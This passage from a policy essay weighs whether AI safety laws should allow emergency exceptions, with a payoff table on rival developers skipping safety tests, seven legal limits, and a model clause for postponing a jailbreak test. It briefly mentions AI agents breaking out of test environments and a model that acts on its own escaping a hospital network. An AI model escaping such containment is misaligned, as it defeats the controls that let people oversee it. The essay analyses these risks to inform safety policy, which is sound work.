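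Slow court cases also favour the government. Portugal's motorway and Michigan's coal plant both kept operating while their opponents won in court. A ruling could still stop an AI model, but only if the developer keeps it on its own servers. Anthropic disabled Fable within hours, and could do so again after a ruling. No judge can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

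### Do exceptions spread or lapse?

The EU's renewable energy rule is the best example of an exception that spread. It began as an 18-month emergency measure and became a lasting presumption, and versions for other industries followed. The American clean-air exemption, which no president used before 2025, also supports the view that exceptions spread.

But the European rule grew weaker as it spread. Each extension also needed a new law, which gave opponents a chance to stop it, as Emma Wiesner tried to do in the European Parliament.

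Other exceptions have been brief or rare. The emergency orders that kept American power plants running in extreme weather between 2020 and 2024 all expired, most of them within days, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine after 79 days. The "God Squad" granted no exemption from the Endangered Species Act between 1992 and the Gulf oil decision in 2026. The order against Fable and Mythos, which restricted a company instead of exempting one, lasted 18 days.

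These short-lived measures mostly answered a passing event, and few people had built a business on them. Renewable energy companies plan investments for decades and want the rule to last. The AI race is more like renewable energy because it has no agreed end, and if an exemption gave one company a two-month gain, its competitors could fairly ask for the same. Exemptions are therefore likely to spread within the industry, although this is a prediction from incentives, and no such exemption exists to test it on. An exemption for one named model would have a natural limit, because developers replace their models quickly, but people could cite it as a political precedent long after the model was replaced.

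### The case for flexibility

The best reason to allow exceptions is that delay can be dangerous. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, and attackers may find the same flaws with other tools while it is being tested. Critics of the June order made this point. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt network defenders and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, quotes a security researcher who called it an "own goal", and adds that all software has flaws that need patching.

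Both were objecting to the sudden withdrawal of a tested model. Their objections show that a rule that allows only release or shutdown will sometimes do harm, but not that anyone should release an untested model. Rasser (2026) argues for steps in between in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Returning Mythos to about 100 organisations before its full release was one such step, and it harmed defenders less than a complete ban.

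A second, political reason is that a rule without exceptions may give its opponents grounds to abolish it. The history of the Endangered Species Act offers some support for this. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter, and the Act then gave the government no way to exempt such a project. Congress responded by creating the God Squad, a committee that could grant exemptions, and the rest of the Act survived. The new exception may have saved the Act, but the fish still lost its habitat. The committee refused to exempt the dam, and in 1979 Congress exempted it anyway through a spending bill.

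The claim that a legislature will repeal a safety law unless it contains an exception is plausible but unproven, and recent AI rules give mixed evidence for it. Trump revoked the 2023 reporting requirement, which had no exception, but he objected to the whole order that contained it, so an exception would hardly have helped. The EU's rules on high-risk systems did have an exception, the Article 46 derogation, and legislators still postponed the rules for everyone. The claim is strongest where compliance would stop something that many voters want.

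### Two developers and a shared risk

The main reply to the case for flexibility is that two developers who each relax their safeguards to keep up may both end up worse off. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this mathematically as a competition between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can save time by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them, and it can also rise when teams know more about one another's progress.

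A simpler version has two developers, A and B, who each either test their model or skip the tests. The lead is worth 10 points. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each, and if only one skips, that one gets all 10. Each developer who skips adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which A and B would each lose 40 points. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore 4 points each if one skips and 8 each if both do.

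| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| **A skips** | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B tests, A does better by skipping (6 instead of 5). If B skips, A also does better by skipping (−3 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both skip and end with −3, even if neither is reckless or mistaken. Both would have had 5 if they had tested.

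A binding safety law that fines anyone 2 points for skipping tests changes the result. Skipping then brings 4 against a rival who tests and −5 against one who doesn't, and testing is the better choice in both cases. An exception that lifts the fine whenever a rival is close would restore the original payoffs just when the temptation to skip is greatest. If the exception covers A alone, B has good reason to demand the same.

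Supporters of flexibility answer that a national law doesn't bind a foreign rival. Suppose B is abroad, pays no fine and skips its tests. A loses 4 points if it tests and 3 if an exception lets it skip. This is the most serious argument for an exception, and it holds in this example. But A gains only one point, because it wins back 5 points of the lead and takes on 4 points of additional risk, and the chance of catastrophe doubles from 10% to 20%. If each untested model added more than 12.5 percentage points to that chance, A would do better to test even though B did not. A would also do better to test if it were far enough ahead to keep the lead anyway, since skipping would then only add risk.

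The numbers are invented, and real developers don't know theirs. Supporters and opponents of a race exception disagree largely about how much a few weeks' lead is worth and how much danger an untested model adds. Testing provides evidence about the danger, so a developer that skips it has less basis for claiming that the danger is small. The table also counts only what A and B stand to lose. A government that includes its citizens' losses might put the loss from a catastrophe at 60 instead of 40. A's extra risk would then subtract 6 points against a gain of 5, so the government should refuse the exception even though the company's own figures would justify requesting it.

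## Limits that could be placed on an AI safety exception

The example of the two developers left some room for an exception, and some emergencies, such as an attack on hospital computers that a new model could help to stop, would make a stronger case for one than a race does. A legislature that wanted to allow for such an emergency without giving officials a general licence could draw on seven kinds of limit, all of which exist in some law or bill, though few of those laws concern AI.

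### What counts as an emergency, and who decides

A narrow trigger needs criteria that a judge can check, such as the Federal Power Act's list of emergencies, which served this purpose in the Campbell case. The National Emergencies Act has no such list, and Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform* describes the decision to declare an emergency as within the president's "near total discretion".

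The U.S. House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would add a modest emergency trigger. The version reported to the full House in April would let the president control the general distribution of a material to civilians only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The control could last a year, plus up to 180 days if he told Congress that national defence required it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, praised the committee for narrowing the Act's Title I powers to declared emergencies, but the reported text doesn't go that far. The Pentagon could still place an order for one company's AI model without a declared emergency, because such an order is hardly control of general distribution.

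Laws often require officials to publish findings that the trigger for an exception has been met, but officials can meet that requirement with boilerplate. On 11 June 2026 President Trump told Defense Secretary Hegseth that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. His statement repeats, almost word for word, the Defense Production Act's test for letting companies make joint production plans. A useful finding for an AI exception would have to name the attack and give the evidence for it. Somin (2026) writes in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that such powers are meant for extraordinary, unexpected crises, a standard that a competitor's next model would rarely meet because it is rarely unexpected.

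The second limit bars anyone who would gain from the decision from making it. The House bill would deny the Act's financial aid to any company in which the president, the vice president or a member of the committee that oversees the Act holds at least 20%, counting the shares of spouses, children and children-in-law. Officials could still favour a political ally's project without owning any of it. Roll Call reported in October that the Act's money was going to energy projects that Republicans backed.

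The people who know most about an AI model are often the ones who want to use it. The National Security Agency can measure a model's hacking ability better than almost anyone, and it also has uses for a model that hacks well. An independent regulator would know less, and in the United States it might still answer to the same president. But having the regulator decide on exemptions would at least make the agency submit a written case to someone who could refuse it.

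### What nobody may waive, and what replaces the rest

Some laws include duties that apply in every emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state depart from many of its obligations in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never from the ban on torture. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires a legal review when its emergency waiver is used.

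Legislators must choose a fixed core of safeguards before they know what the emergency will be. A list of essential AI tests from 2020 would probably not have mentioned agents that break out of their test environments. Legislators could reduce this problem by including duties that take almost no time, so that urgency is never a reason to waive them. Examples are reporting incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns, and telling the truth about which tests the developer ran.

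For duties that officials can waive, legislators can require substitute protection. Nature law requires equivalent replacement, which is a poor fit for a risk of catastrophe. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act is a more useful model. An employer that cannot meet a new workplace standard in time may get a temporary variance, but it must take all available steps to protect workers in the meantime and have a programme for complying as soon as practicable. To get a permanent variance, an employer must prove that its own method keeps workers as safe as the standard would.

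No AI developer could offer that proof for a test it had not run, but it could still limit how many people can use the model. If only 40 hospital networks have access, fewer people can misuse it, whatever the missing test would have found. This limit protects much less against a model that acts on its own, because the model might also get out of a hospital's network.

### Expiry unless legislators vote

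Democracy's *Rebalancing National Security* notes that presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and that for more than 40 years Congress ignored its duty to consider regular votes on ending one. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) shows how quietly renewal happens, with four renewals appearing in the Congressional Record on a November day when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds.

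Several bills would reverse the default, so that an emergency would end unless Congress approved it. One of them, the ARTICLE ONE Act, was before the Senate in 2019, according to *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019). Senator Rand Paul's *REPUBLIC Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) had the same purpose. Reps. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026, and the House sent it to committee. An earlier version had passed a House committee in September 2024, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Cohen, 2026).

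The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) works as follows:

- A declaration lapses after 30 days unless Congress passes a resolution approving it. If an attack prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start when it first convenes.
- Congress must also approve each power the president wants to use, and members can strike a power from his list while approving the rest.
- Committees have 10 days to act before the resolution moves on without them, and debate in the Senate has a time limit, so a minority cannot block the vote.
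- If Congress doesn't approve, the president cannot declare an emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term.
- Each yearly renewal needs another vote.

The ban on repeat declarations would matter most for AI. Without it, a president could declare one 30-day emergency after another throughout an AI race lasting several years.

A vote is a weak check when the president's party controls both chambers, and Congress could start renewing powers out of habit. It could also fail to renew a power the country still needs. Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* accepts that risk for laws Congress passes in response to a crisis, and suggests that they expire after four or five years. A failure to renew them would probably reflect real disagreement about whether the crisis continued. Canaparo (2022), in *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, testimony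 for the Heritage Foundation, thought Congress could do little with procedural checks. He preferred a two-year cap, with Congress granting powers case by case when a president asks.

Two years is too long for a safety test, since developers replace their models within months. The Defense Production Act also has an expiry date, but Congress seems willing to move it. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the Act's powers would expire in December, and the House bill would extend them to 2031.

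### Secret findings and quick reviews

When publishing a finding would help an attacker, the government usually tells a few legislators in confidence instead. American law on covert action requires the president to sign a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees or, in extraordinary circumstances, only to eight congressional leaders. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would similarly require briefings on the Pentagon's stakes in private companies (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

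No such duty applied when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June. Four House members, two from each party, had to write to Secretary Lutnick afterward to ask for information.

Legislators who know about a decision can still be unable to change it. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, four senior senators from both parties privately asked the department to extend its deadline, but it did not, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*. Legislators who are notified in secret can do even less, because they cannot object publicly. Notifying them therefore works best if the law also sets a date for publishing the finding, so that the officials who sign it know they will have to defend it.

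The last limit is review by a court or an expert body, done quickly enough to affect the outcome. The House bill would send every lawsuit over the Defense Production Act straight to the D.C. Circuit, skipping the trial court, but it sets no deadline. That court heard Anthropic's case quickly and still took more than five months from its first order to its ruling. At that pace, a dispute over an eight-week test would be settled long after the test was due to end.

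Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US Attorney General may authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected.

Critics of that court point out that it has approved nearly all the applications it received. Judges in general hesitate to question claims about security. Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* quotes the Supreme Court's promise in June 2025 not to "cavalierly interfere" with the other branches' judgements on foreign affairs. Technical experts with security clearances might be more willing to challenge claims on a narrower question, such as whether a tested model could do the same job.

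### A clause for postponing one test

Suppose a law requires eight weeks of independent tests before a developer gives anyone outside the company access to a frontier model. One of them is a jailbreak test. A clause that lets a developer postpone that test, using all seven limits, might read:

During a declared emergency, an exception could let the safety regulator postpone the jailbreak test for one named model. The regulator would first have to publish a finding that a particular attack is under way or likely within 30 days, that this model would help to stop it, and that no fully tested model would be adequate. The developer, and any agency that wants to use the model, could give evidence but could not take part in the decision. Nobody could postpone the tests for biological weapons and loss of control, and the developer would still have to report incidents, protect employees who report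 dangers, and tell the truth about its testing. Until the model passed, the developer would have to keep it on its own servers, record its use, and give access only to organisations named in the finding. The permission would end after 30 days, unless the legislature extended it once, by a recorded vote, for another 30. When the permission ended, the developer would have to withdraw the model if it had not passed. The regulator could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have to send the full finding to a legislative committee and a court within two days and publish it within a year. The court, with expert advisers, would have seven more days to decide whether the evidence supports the finding. If it did not, access would end at once.

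Suppose attackers start shutting down hospital computers on 1 June. On 2 June the regulator signs a finding that names 40 hospital networks, which get access that day. The court must rule by 11 June. If the developer starts the jailbreak test on 2 June, the test finishes on 28 July, four days before an extended permission would end on 1 August. A developer that waits a week to start will have to withdraw the model.

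Suppose the only news on 1 June is that a foreign rival will release a comparable model in a month. The regulator cannot sign, because a release isn't an attack. Officials might argue that attackers will use the rival's model, but they would need evidence of a particular attack.

| Rule | What could go wrong without it | What could still go wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Officials call a rival's launch an emergency | They exaggerate a real attack |
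| 2. Separate decision-maker | An agency approves its own request | The president puts pressure on the regulator |
| 3. Fixed core | The developer skips every test and hides it | The model has a danger that no core test covers |
| 4. Substitute protection | Anyone can use the model | Someone steals a hospital's login |
| 5. Expiry | A postponed test never happens | Legislators extend without asking questions |
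| 6. Notice | Nobody outside the government knows the reasons | The committee objects but cannot say so publicly |
| 7. Review | A finding without evidence stands | Judges accept weak evidence |

Rule 4 supports several of the others, because an expiry date or a ruling would have little effect once the developer had published the model's weights.

### Whether secrecy and speed defeat the clause

A closed court can read a secret finding, but it usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and an AI clause could require one in every case. Officials might also postpone a test secretly and never tell the court, so that only insiders would know. This is one reason to keep the protection for employees among the core safeguards.

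The clause deals with speed by letting access start before the review. Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* defends the 30-day period on the same ground, that it keeps flexibility immediately after a crisis. Under the clause, an unjustified permission could last at most nine days before the court had to end it. But some cyberattacks are over in hours, and a ruling on those would come too late to limit anything. Preparing in advance would help more than speeding up the ruling. A regulator could approve lists of hospitals and power companies before a crisis, as South Korea had prepared its checks on diagnostic tests before the pandemic.

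### A government that uses another power

The hardest objection to answer is that a determined government will go around the clause. In 2018 Congress would not give Trump the $5.6 billion he wanted for a border wall, and in February 2019 he declared an emergency to pay for it. The Cato Institute recounts that he said, "I didn't need to do this," and added that he wanted to build it faster. In 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one statute and then used two others.

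The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create another way around such limits. It would let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under priority orders. The Act's definition of critical technologies includes emerging technologies that the Commerce Department controls under the export law behind the Fable letter, so it could cover a frontier model. Agencies would report these waivers once a year. The bill otherwise mentions AI only as a field that a new subcommittee should consider studying, and it does not protect developers that refuse military uses. If Congress passed both this bill and the model clause, it should write the testing duty into a statute, because the president could waive only regulations.

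The ARTICLE ONE Act would also leave many routes open. It covers only powers that depend on a declared national emergency, so it would not affect priority orders, clean-air exemptions or the "God Squad". It also excludes emergencies that rely solely on the economic powers law behind the 2025 tariffs.

On 4 March 2026, in response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Rep. Sam Liccardo proposed adding a ban on retaliation to the Defense Production Act. The amendment would have forbidden agencies to blacklist companies that refuse to let their high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm Americans, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Liccardo (2026) accepted that the Pentagon may ignore a company's advice or buy from someone else, and objected only to punishing the company. The House Financial Services Committee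 rejected the amendment 25 to 16, along party lines.

French Hill, the Republican chairman, answered that the Act is for managing scarcity and that the committee should be wary of "undercutting all government authority". He also said that buying technology for uses a vendor dislikes isn't necessarily punishment. Warren Davidson, the bill's Republican sponsor, thought it was too soon because the House had not settled its policy on AI. Hill's point about scarcity also counts against the Pentagon's threat to use the Act, since a company can copy a finished model at little cost. The computing power to run the model may be scarce, however.

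The amendment could have mattered in court. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company had refused an essential contract term, which is the conduct Liccardo wanted to protect. Judges would still have had to decide when a refusal to buy becomes a punishment. Excluding Anthropic from its own military contracts looks like a refusal to buy, while excluding it from other companies' contracts looks more like a punishment.

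Another proposal is for Congress to bar presidents from using emergency powers to override state, county or city rules on data centres and their energy supply, including zoning and permits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes this proposal in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, which credits the idea to Public Citizen, a consumer group. Under such a rule, a president could not do for a data centre's power line what the Energy Department did for the Sable pipeline. But one county could then hold up a line that several states need.

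AI Now's proposal covers buildings and power, not the models that developers train in them, but legislators could adapt it. A one-sentence provision that no emergency power displaces a state's AI safety law would counter the broad reading of the Defense Production Act that Judge Wilson adopted in the Sable case. A clause like the one in the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which a later law overrides the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares the override, would strengthen that provision. A future Congress could still repeal the protection, but officials would find it harder to argue that an old, general statute already overrides it.
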